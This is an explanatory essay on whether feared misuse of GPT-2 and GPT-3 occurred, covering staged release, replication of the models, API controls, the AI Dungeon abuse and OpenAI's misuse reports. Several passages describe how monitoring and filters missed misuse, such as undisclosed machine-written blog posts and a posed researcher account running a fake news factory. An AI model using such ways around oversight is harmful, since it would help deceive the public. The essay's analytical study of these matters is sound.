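# Did the feared misuse of GPT-2 and GPT-3 happen?

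## The two models and what their makers warned of

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models that the research company OpenAI announced in February 2019 and in 2020. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text, which enables it to write. OpenAI feared that people would use the models to mass-produce fake news, impersonation, spam and fraud, so it restricted access to both. It released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, and watched for misuse between releases. It called this staged release. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and offered access through an API, a service that let customers send text to the model and let OpenAI monitor their use and cut them off.

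Many researchers thought the fears were overblown. Whether they were right depends on what OpenAI warned of. Its warnings were vaguer than the headlines at the time in some places and more careful in others.

### What the models could do

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that introduced GPT-2, OpenAI reported that the model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, using only pages that someone had linked to on Reddit, a discussion site, and whose links had earned at least three points from other users.

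GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though well below the level of specialised programs. It set a record on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, with 70.7% correct against 63.7% for the previous best program and more than 92% for people.

GPT-2's prose worried the staff. A user types an opening, called the prompt, and the model continues it. In one prompt from the blog post, scientists in a remote valley in the Andes discover a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, reprints part of GPT-2's continuation, which reads like a newspaper's science page. Its expert, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, has a plausible name and affiliation, and he and his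 companions find a natural fountain between two peaks. But the unicorns have a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next, and they are described as new to science even though the mystery about them has lasted almost two centuries.

That was one of the better samples. OpenAI chose its examples by hand, and reported that about half of all attempts were reasonable on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, with poorer results on technical ones. Its listed failures included repetition, abrupt changes of subject and fires burning under water. The reporter who tried the full model for MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) similarly found that the text was often remarkably realistic, but that a lot of the time it was only superficially coherent gibberish or seemed to come straight from news sites.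 Anyone who wanted to pass off GPT-2's output as a person's work would therefore have had to read it first.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts to give it a style or a task, allowed more control. OpenAI reported that after fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, it could generate reviews with a chosen star rating and type of product. Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of trained parameters, can fine-tune it without asking the maker and run it unobserved. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open model. GPT-2 became one in stages during 2019, while OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private.

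GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) focused on how GPT-3 could often do a task when given only an instruction or a few dozen examples in the prompt, with its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning had typically required thousands of examples for each task. From such prompts, GPT-3 did three-digit arithmetic, unscrambled words and used an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition. It could also write news articles of several paragraphs that human judges found hard to tell from real ones.

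The weaknesses had shrunk, but GPT-3 still lost coherence, repeated itself and contradicted itself over long passages. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. It was also expensive and awkward to run, which in 2020 would have been an obstacle even to someone who had the weights. For a spammer, though, the change in method mattered more than any test score, because describing the wanted message in plain words had replaced assembling a training set.

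### The worry before the models

In 2018, before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a large group made up mostly of academics at Oxford and Cambridge, along with some OpenAI employees, published a report called "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence". As Shevlane recounts, they defined malicious use loosely, as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They argued that the same system often serves good and bad ends, so that a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. They also observed that AI spreads fast, since researchers publish openly and others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. They left open whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing, or not publish at all, and called for debate.

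A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered colleagues asking whether GPT-2 meant they now had "deep fakes for text", and whether to worry. Around the turn of 2019, he sat in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples for his colleagues, alarming several of them. He also told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly symbolic, a way to try out new publishing habits before they became urgent. By this account, the alarm came from reading samples. Nobody had yet measured whether the samples fooled anyone, or asked what a propagandist would pay for them.

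### The GPT-2 warnings

In the announcement OpenAI first named some welcome uses, among them writing assistants and better translation. It then wrote that it could also "imagine" four malicious ones:

- to "generate misleading news articles"
- to "impersonate others online"
- to automate the production of "abusive or faked content to post on social media"
- to automate the production of "spam/phishing content" (phishing is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant harmful software)

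OpenAI added that there might be other misuses it could not yet anticipate, and it gave no reasoning for any item on its list. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list without anything like a rigorous risk assessment. The objection was mostly right, although the review generator did show that the model could produce one kind of fake on demand. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, came to share the EFF's view. Five years later, in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, he conceded that the team had not run enough experiments to justify each item. He said no experiment supported the impersonation warning, whereas a study comparing real and synthetic articles had given the discussion of fake news some basis.

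The announcement contains no date or forecast for when misuse might occur. Clark, however, told MIT Technology Review that if the technology matured, which he thought would take "one or two years", people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. His forecast implies that misuse would become possible between early 2020 and early 2021, but not that it would necessarily follow. In 2024, however, he wrote that the team had seen these misuses as imminent.

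Scale was central to the worry, but OpenAI never put a number on it. The announcement refers to deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale" and to a falling cost of disinformation. In an interview on the day of the release, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Miles Brundage, another member of the policy staff, said that the model's samples were coherent and that it could produce them at a superhuman rate. GPT-2 could therefore be a concern even if it wrote worse than a person.

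OpenAI mentioned, as possible misusers, malicious actors, "some of which are political in nature", who were already using fake accounts and teams of trolls to harass people online. Such actors include those running influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to sway public opinion, often by a state. Later in 2019, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had been unsure how best to characterise the risk at the time of the announcement. They sorted possible misusers by skill. The least skilled were people with few resources who might be ideologues or merely curious. Next were programmers of moderate ability who could build a product, such as a tool for web spam. The most skilled were "advanced persistent threats", the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, especially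 state-sponsored ones. They also narrowed one of the four warnings, from impersonation in general to impersonation in email.

### The GPT-3 warnings

Brown and colleagues gave misuse its own section. They wrote that a powerful language model could aid any harmful activity that depends on producing text. Their examples repeated misinformation, spam and phishing from the 2019 GPT-2 list and added abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, in which a swindler invents an identity or a story to get information or access from a victim. They did not illustrate the abuse of legal and governmental processes, but flooding a public consultation with invented letters would be an example. Impersonation no longer had its own entry, though pretexting covers much of it.

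"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, argued that many of the harmful activities it listed are held back by the need for people who can write well, so a model that writes well could make them easier to carry out. It called GPT-3's news articles a "concerning milestone" for that reason.

OpenAI had been monitoring forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and Brown and colleagues judged that the threat from low- and middle-skilled actors was "not immediate", though big gains in reliability could change that. Because state-backed groups do not discuss their plans in public, Brown and colleagues consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had seen no discernible change since GPT-2 in the operations that language models might help. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly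 shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their content were still at a very early stage.

Brown and colleagues illustrated the reliability problem with a hypothetical disinformation bot on social media, 99% of whose posts make sense. The bot saves its operator labour, but someone still has to read the posts and remove the incoherent 1%, and that person's reading speed limits the size of the operation. They expected researchers to "eventually" build models consistent and steerable enough to interest wrongdoers, but gave no year. They opened the discussion by saying that they wrote about harms to encourage work on them, not because they believed the harms outweighed the benefits.

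By mid-2020, OpenAI's list of feared misuses had grown, but the company sounded less worried that they would happen soon. The GPT-3 paper claimed that misuse would come once the models became reliable, so the fact that GPT-3 itself saw little misuse does not disprove this.

The analysts' advice also contains the main objection to the warnings. Richard Socher, then chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review in 2019, "You don't need AI to create fake news". His point concerns marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that writes adds a great deal if writing is the main expense of a fraud or propaganda campaign, but little if the main expense is finding an audience or collecting the money. Phishing is harder to judge this way. Brown and colleagues described it as already cheap, easy and profitable,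 and expected language models to make it cheaper still, but cheaper text makes less difference to a crime that already costs next to nothing.

### "Too dangerous to release"

Most people who remember the episode remember the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is not in the announcement. Gizmodo's headline presented this as a claim by the company, which it described as backed by Elon Musk. TechRadar's, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, left out who had deemed it so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who saw the phrase in the press that year, called it an "overwrought headline".

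OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the company's representatives also said they had not known the model to be dangerous but had not been completely sure it was safe. They said they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

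OpenAI contributed to the headlines, though. It briefed selected journalists on condition that they all publish on the same day, and gave a few of them access to the full model, which outside researchers did not have. The Next Web found the briefing muddled, half about one program and half about the ethics of releasing such programs at all. Clark told 80,000 Hours that leading with the risk was deliberate. He compared it to a lawn-mower maker announcing a "slightly leaky mower". The theory was that the press thought such flaws got too little coverage and might host a better discussion if someone offered them one. His colleague Amanda Askell said in the same interview that they did not feel comfortable releasing the model and wanted to be open about it. A reporter on deadline could easily shorten that to "too dangerous", which presented OpenAI's doubt as a finding.

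### What would count as the warnings coming true

In 2019 The Next Web found nothing definitively dangerous about GPT-2. In 2024 Clark wrote that everything on the GPT-2 list had happened, mostly with far better systems released much later, and that the effects so far seemed smaller than he had expected. Both statements can be true, because "it happened" may mean that someone did it once in a laboratory or that thousands of criminals do it every day.

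OpenAI's researchers had begun to draw the necessary distinctions. Solaiman and colleagues separated talk about misuse from progress toward it, for which they wanted to see code or documentation, and Brown and colleagues separated discussion, experimentation and successful deployment. With two further steps this becomes a scale of five levels of evidence:

1. Discussed. People talk about the misuse, in a risk report or on a criminal forum.
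2. Demonstrated. Researchers or hobbyists get a model to do it. GPT-2 reached this level for fake news on the day of its announcement, when MIT Technology Review printed the model's invented report of Russia declaring war on the United States.
3. Used by a real wrongdoer, against people who do not know that they are dealing with a machine.
4. Common. Many wrongdoers do it, as a matter of routine.
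5. Shown to cause harm. Victims lose money, say, or voters believe something false, and investigators can trace the damage to the generated text.

A misuse doesn't have to go through these stages in order. One well-aimed fraud can do harm even if such fraud is rare, and spam can be common but do very little harm if filters stop it. Each piece of evidence also needs a date and the name of the model. A scam run in 2023 with a newer system supports the general worry about language models, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous in 2019.

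Amateurs tend to plan on public forums, so finding no discussion of misuse there is fairly good evidence that little is going on. Intelligence services and professional criminals hide their methods, so a lack of recorded misuse by them may mean only that nobody has caught them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that finding no misuse did not rule it out.

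## GPT-2's staged release and the search for misuse in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI did not announce that it would release GPT-2 in four steps. It published the smallest version, kept back the other three and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when OpenAI updated its announcement and published the next size up. The whole timetable, with what OpenAI put out alongside each model, looked like this:

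| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

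OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but these are the same models. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8% of the size of the full one and the May version at about a quarter.

Larger models generally write more coherently, so OpenAI planned to use what people did with a weaker version to guide its decision about releasing a stronger one. In May it judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest but substantially less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. It said it had considered how easily different users could generate coherent text, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish an equivalent, and how much people wanted the model for good purposes. It did not say how much misuse would have stopped the next release. In August it said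 only that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model in a few months.

A lack of misuse of a weak model is limited evidence that a stronger one is safe. If nobody abuses a model with 124 million parameters, the reason may be that its text is poor, which is also why OpenAI thought it safe to publish. The evidence becomes more useful only as the published model gets closer to the withheld one. OpenAI also couldn't take a release back. In the licence, it asked users to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output, but Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this.

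### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI's small policy team did most of the work. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled being alarmed in April 2019 when a colleague pointed out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. The team talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence, and built some proofs of concept. Mainly, it monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues treated public discussion on these sites as an early sign of private work.

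Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers into three tiers (people with little skill, programmers of moderate ability, and state-level groups), each of which called for a different kind of monitoring. Their example for the least skilled tier was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Trolls fed it abuse until it produced abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it. GPT-2 does not keep learning from its users, so Solaiman and colleagues thought the same tactic was unlikely to work, but trolls could still give it vile prompts.

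Solaiman and colleagues worried more about programmers of moderate ability, who could build a fake-news generator or a spambot. Hobbyists had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to Discord, a chat service, and shared the code. The researchers saw high potential for abuse in these tools, since malicious groups organise on the same sites. But they expected that turning such a tool into a working malicious product would take a long time, and they rated the immediate risk as minimal.

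OpenAI considered state-level groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but these were also the groups it could see least. It said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and looked to governments and to companies that specialise in tracking them. Its monitoring was therefore most thorough for the people least able to do damage.

### What it found

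People discussed misusing GPT-2 after its announcement. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning had prompted some of the discussion it was monitoring for. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants understood little about machine learning, and later checks found no evidence that they were able to carry out any misuse. The team found a few explicit public plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

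By November there was still some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found nobody who had written code or documentation for a tool to do either. A good tool would have been hard to make because GPT-2 still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing template messages reliably. Solaiman and colleagues expected that to change once somebody offered an easy interface. They wrote that, for the time being, threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". On the five-level scale of evidence, nothing they had seen from would-be wrongdoers went beyond "discussed".

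Meanwhile, other people built many things with the smaller versions of GPT-2 within months. One developer trained a tool on about two million files to complete lines of computer code. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, built a text editor in which the model suggests the next passage. Others made chatbots, poetry generators, a text adventure game and an experimental program for answering medical questions. The lack of spam tools therefore can't be explained just by the model being too new or too hard to use. Either spammers saw little reason to use it, or they kept their work private.

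Solaiman and colleagues had little to report about state-level groups. They mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name the governments or describe the experiments.

### What the outside partners contributed

OpenAI gave four university research groups access to the larger versions and considered their results when deciding to publish the last one. For Cornell University's study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, then asked 200 people per version to rate the stories. In its November release post, OpenAI gave the average credibility as 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, though Kreps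 and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. OpenAI said the small gain made it more inclined to publish, since a model almost as convincing was already available. But when researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts, each version produced propaganda that mostly kept to its ideology. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

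Researchers outside OpenAI's partnerships had to wait for the public versions. The partners had agreed to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. A developer that picks its own testers may miss uses that other people would have thought of. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that testers could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

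### The copies

OpenAI acknowledged in February that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced the model. The method was public and the training text came from the open web, so the remaining obstacle was computing, which Shevlane estimates cost $25,000 to $50,000. Google was sometimes willing to provide this for free because it wanted researchers to train large models on its own chips rather than those of its rival Nvidia. The four most important projects of 2019 all ran on Google's cloud service.

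A team from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released Grover in late May, after less than two months' work. They trained it on news articles so that it could write a fake story to match a given headline and web address. Test readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than that of human writers. The team built Grover partly to show that such a model could also be turned into a detector. Like OpenAI, they kept the largest version off the web, but they published the training code and emailed the full model to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted these researchers by searching for their names on Google.

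Zellers thought the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would have no defence ready when wrongdoers built their own. His group had first asked for GPT-2, but OpenAI offered access to a demonstration of one of the middle-sized versions, which the group thought useless for its research.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using computing from Google that he valued at around $43,000. Jack Clark of OpenAI called him the next day and described the possible misuses in more detail than the company's announcement had, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, conceded to him that releasing GPT-2 would do little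 direct harm. He argued instead that AI laboratories should get used to holding back before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private.

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he compared the two models on three standard tests of word prediction, where a lower score is better. On one, LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He doubted that his model wrote well enough to be even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he worried that somebody could use it as a starting point for a better one. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and had mainly used too little data.

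OpenAI published the 774-million version on 20 August. Two days later anyone could download a close copy of the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, described how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built the copy by adapting the Grover team's code. The Grover team had published that code but held back its own largest model, which was the same size as the students' copy. The paper valued the computing needed at about 50,000 dollars. According to Shevlane, the project used 500,000 dollars' worth of free computing, mostly on extra training runs that turned out worse than the first. Aaron Gokaslan thought that a patient person could do it for under 10,000. On most tests the copy scored a little below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million version.

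Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, in September. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists. CTRL weakened that argument because users could choose the style of its text, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy-theory forum. The Salesforce team discussed the ethics of release with the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, but did not contact OpenAI's policy staff. That month the Grover team also published its largest model, on the grounds that several others were now available.

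Some companies still limited what they released. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 kept their models to the sizes that OpenAI had already published. AI21 did so out of respect for colleagues, although it thought the fake-news risk was overemphasised. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press. Companies have managers and public relations staff who can stop a release, whereas two students at a university didn't need anyone's permission.

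Shevlane estimates that withholding GPT-2 kept malicious actors from downloading a similar model for about four to seven months. OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, so for about the last ten weeks people could get a slightly worse version elsewhere. Cameron admitted that these copies contributed to the decision to publish in November. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that secrecy could no longer work for a model that OpenAI had already described in public.

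The copies meant that OpenAI could justify withholding GPT-2 only as a delay. OpenAI and its partners did use the time to run the credibility surveys, the extremism study and most of the work on detection. But such a delay gets shorter as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, passed on a recipe for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch at that speed and price.

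### How much "no strong evidence" proves

In November, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 and reported that its search had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Because the full model became public only that day, the finding covers just the smaller versions. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for eleven weeks, the 355-million version for about six months and the smallest for nearly nine.

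Its most informative part covers a period when OpenGPT-2 and CTRL were free to download. If only the lack of weights had held amateurs back, some sign of misuse might have appeared in September or October, but OpenAI saw none. This suggests that low-skilled bad actors lacked something besides the weights, though ten weeks is a short trial, particularly since Solaiman and colleagues expected malicious tools to take time to build.

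The search method limits the finding more than its dates do. A downloaded model sends no data back to its maker, so OpenAI could monitor what people said about GPT-2 but not how they used it. Finding actual use would have required detecting machine-written text on the open web, and the detectors of 2019 were not accurate enough. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a million are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written posts. It would catch 950 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,950 human ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, half would be. OpenAI said in August that a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect. A serious propagandist would probably fine-tune. The Middlebury researchers suggested that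 if a detector almost never mislabels human writing, flagging even one or two per cent of the texts from a single network of accounts is grounds for suspicion. Investigators would still have to suspect a network before they could test it this way.

The finding is therefore most informative about amateurs, who plan in the open, and least informative about intelligence services. It is moderately informative about programmers who sell spam software, since they have customers but no reason to post their code. For state-backed groups, the reassurance from the threat analysts OpenAI consulted in 2020 is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own search.

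A very large operation would also have been hard to hide, however well written its text, because it would have needed many accounts or many victims, and both leave traces besides the text itself. Any misuse of GPT-2 that went unnoticed in 2019 was therefore probably small, not the large-scale misuse OpenAI had feared.

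## GPT-3's controlled service and the abuse OpenAI found

OpenAI could see what customers typed into GPT-3's API and what the model wrote back, whereas it had to search the web for traces of GPT-2's misuse. It opened the API on 11 June 2020 as a free private trial planned to last two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. It needed money for its research. Few organisations other than bigger companies could have benefited from the weights, because the models were so large and expensive to run. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a published model "if it turns out to have harmful applications".

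Employees who talked to Shevlane said the API began less deliberately. Around January 2020, staff built it so that colleagues could experiment with GPT-3, and soon realised they might be able to sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron, the senior employee who had written the fake Brexit stories with GPT-2, said having a product also helped the relationship with Microsoft. A colleague whom Shevlane calls Robin saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Keeping the weights private served both safety and sales, so the decision alone is weak evidence of how much OpenAI feared misuse. Shevlane acknowledges that protection against misuse may have been a bonus of a business plan.

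### How the controls worked

OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. Customers who got in could experiment on a web page or connect their own software to GPT-3. They needed OpenAI's approval before offering that software to the public.

On the review form, developers told OpenAI who their users would be, how much text a user could enter, how much the program would return, and what safeguards it had. They also sent a video of the program handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically answered within two working days. Its staff gave particular weight to how open-ended a program was, because a program that passes any request straight to GPT-3 gives users full access to the model and defeats the other controls. There is little room for abuse in a program that only answers questions about, for example, a shop's returns policy.

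OpenAI refused programs that posted on social media or news sites, and political, deceptive or adult programs. In February 2021 it said explicitly that it would not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Shevlane notes that the rules for GPT-3 also covered risks that OpenAI had not raised about GPT-2, such as medical diagnosis and the extraction of personal information. He thinks finer control encouraged the company to consider finer distinctions between uses.

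In addition to the review, OpenAI limited the length and volume of text. It measured text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the rule for programs that summarise text, which OpenAI sometimes approved if users could enter no more than 150 tokens, about a paragraph. Each customer also had a usage quota and had to apply to raise it. The quota mattered because the price would not have stopped a determined spammer. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI quoted for its largest model, a million posts of 50 tokens each would have cost about $3,000, not counting the prompts.

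According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, and it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading all of that at 250 words a minute would have taken 37,500 people eight hours a day, so OpenAI relied on software. Its content filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and the company set it to be cautious, so it often flagged harmless text. OpenAI also built a classifier for political text, which Cameron said would help show whether anyone was using GPT-3 for propaganda in an American presidential election. Staff sometimes got a log-in from a developer and tried to misuse the developer's program themselves.

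OpenAI could cut off customers for harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (faking grass-roots support). It could also cut off developers who had too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. According to a developer who quoted the notice in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company's reason was that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse better and get in developers' way less.

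### What OpenAI could not see

Monitoring can miss misuse even with better filters, because a text often doesn't reveal what somebody is using it for. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, persuaded a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 to run his prompts. For each self-help post, he wrote a title, a short summary and a few opening sentences, chose among five to ten continuations and barely edited the result. For two weeks he published about one post a day without saying that a machine had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Porr stopped because he had made his point, and OpenAI had not noticed the posts by then.

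Porr told Shevlane that OpenAI could have read every word of his posts without seeing a problem, because it could not see that he was passing them off as human writing. A researcher in the same set of interviews thought it would not be hard to pose as somebody studying fake news and secretly run a "fake news factory" on the same account.

The same difficulty affects most of what OpenAI warned about in 2019. Spam looks like ordinary advertising, and an impersonator's email looks like a genuine one. The free checking tool that OpenAI launched in August 2022 checked for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm, which software can often recognise from the text. It did not check for spam or deception, although OpenAI's rules also banned them.

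### AI Dungeon

The best-documented abuse of GPT-3 took place in a game. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019, a month after OpenAI published the full GPT-2. A player types what a character does, and the model writes what happens next. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game ran on GPT-2 at first and attracted 100,000 players in its first month. Some players used it to write sexual stories. Within months, players were also complaining that the game sometimes put children into sexual scenes. The problem therefore began with GPT-2, soon after OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

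Latitude moved the game to GPT-3 in July 2020, and OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what the model could do. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. The game was also very open-ended.

According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system showed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account, gives a different order of events. In it, Latitude wrote that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and raised the issue with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them. If that is right, OpenAI had no explicit rule against this material for most of the first year of the service.

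Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which it thought too strict for an adventure game, or quickly write its own. It wrote its own and, according to Utah Business, began testing it on 26 April without telling players. The filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Latitude also banned some players by mistake, and its staff read private stories until August 2021, which many players regarded as a betrayal. It later emerged that Latitude had fine-tuned the model on texts that included unsafe material. Latitude removed them and trained a new version, but it wrote that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe material. The game kept producing unsafe scenes unprompted, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written.

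Nobody has published how many stories involved children. A player who found a security flaw downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021, examined 188,000 of them and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31%. That figure includes stories about adults, which Latitude allowed, so it doesn't measure how many broke the new rule. But it shows that sexual fiction was a main use of a product that OpenAI had advertised as a game.

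None of the four warnings from 2019 fits this episode, because they concerned people who deceive or harass others, and AI Dungeon's players knew that a machine was writing. For the same reason, the episode doesn't fit neatly on the five-level scale of evidence, where the third level means use against people who don't know they are dealing with a machine. But members of the public did abuse a product that OpenAI had approved. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had been "ahead of the curve" on political content and "somewhat surprised" by AI Dungeon.

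Latitude later changed its main AI supplier. Other companies began serving the same demand with fewer restrictions. Fortune interviewed 18 developers and founders and concluded that OpenAI had first spurred the market in uncensored AI roleplay and that Meta's open model Llama had accelerated it.

### OpenAI's account of March 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which describes the first two years of the service, reports that the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these purposes, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common.

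OpenAI had built its rules and detection around the dangers that it and outside researchers expected. The main danger expected from GPT-3 was misleading political content, and from Codex, a related model that writes computer code, it was malware. The abuse that staff then found included spam promoting dubious medical products and roleplaying of racist fantasies. They adapted their defences as cases came in, and admitted that they had been slower to deal with misuse where they had no clear policy.

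Medical spam most closely matches the 2019 list, which named spam explicitly. It reaches, or nearly reaches, the third level on the scale of evidence. Real wrongdoers tried it, but OpenAI did not report whether the messages reached anybody or sold anything. Racist roleplay is a weaker match, because the 2019 warning was about abusive content for social media and people may have kept the roleplay private.

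OpenAI searched hardest for political content, but other abuse still stood out, which strengthens the finding that political disinformation did not dominate. But propagandists with any skill would write text that looks like ordinary journalism or opinion, and might use a front company to get access. State propagandists did later use GPT-3. OpenAI's account is therefore good evidence that crude political misuse was not the main problem before March 2022, and weaker evidence about careful operators.

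"Hundreds" is also hard to interpret. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the service a year earlier, and 300 offenders among 30,000 developers would be 1%. But OpenAI did not say whether an "actor" was a developer, a member of the public using a developer's program, or a group, and it did not define what counted as an attempt.

### The wrong guess about length

In a footnote, Brundage and his colleagues described a safeguard aimed at the wrong target. Because influence operations before GPT-3 had employed people to write long misleading pieces by hand, OpenAI concluded that it needed to prevent long text, and limited the length of the model's output. The news articles that had alarmed GPT-3's makers in 2020 also supported that conclusion.

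OpenAI then ran a pilot study that let a small number of customers generate long texts. Restricting length had "little effect on policy violations". The staff came to think the greater risk might be short content that amplifies a misleading story or makes it look popular.

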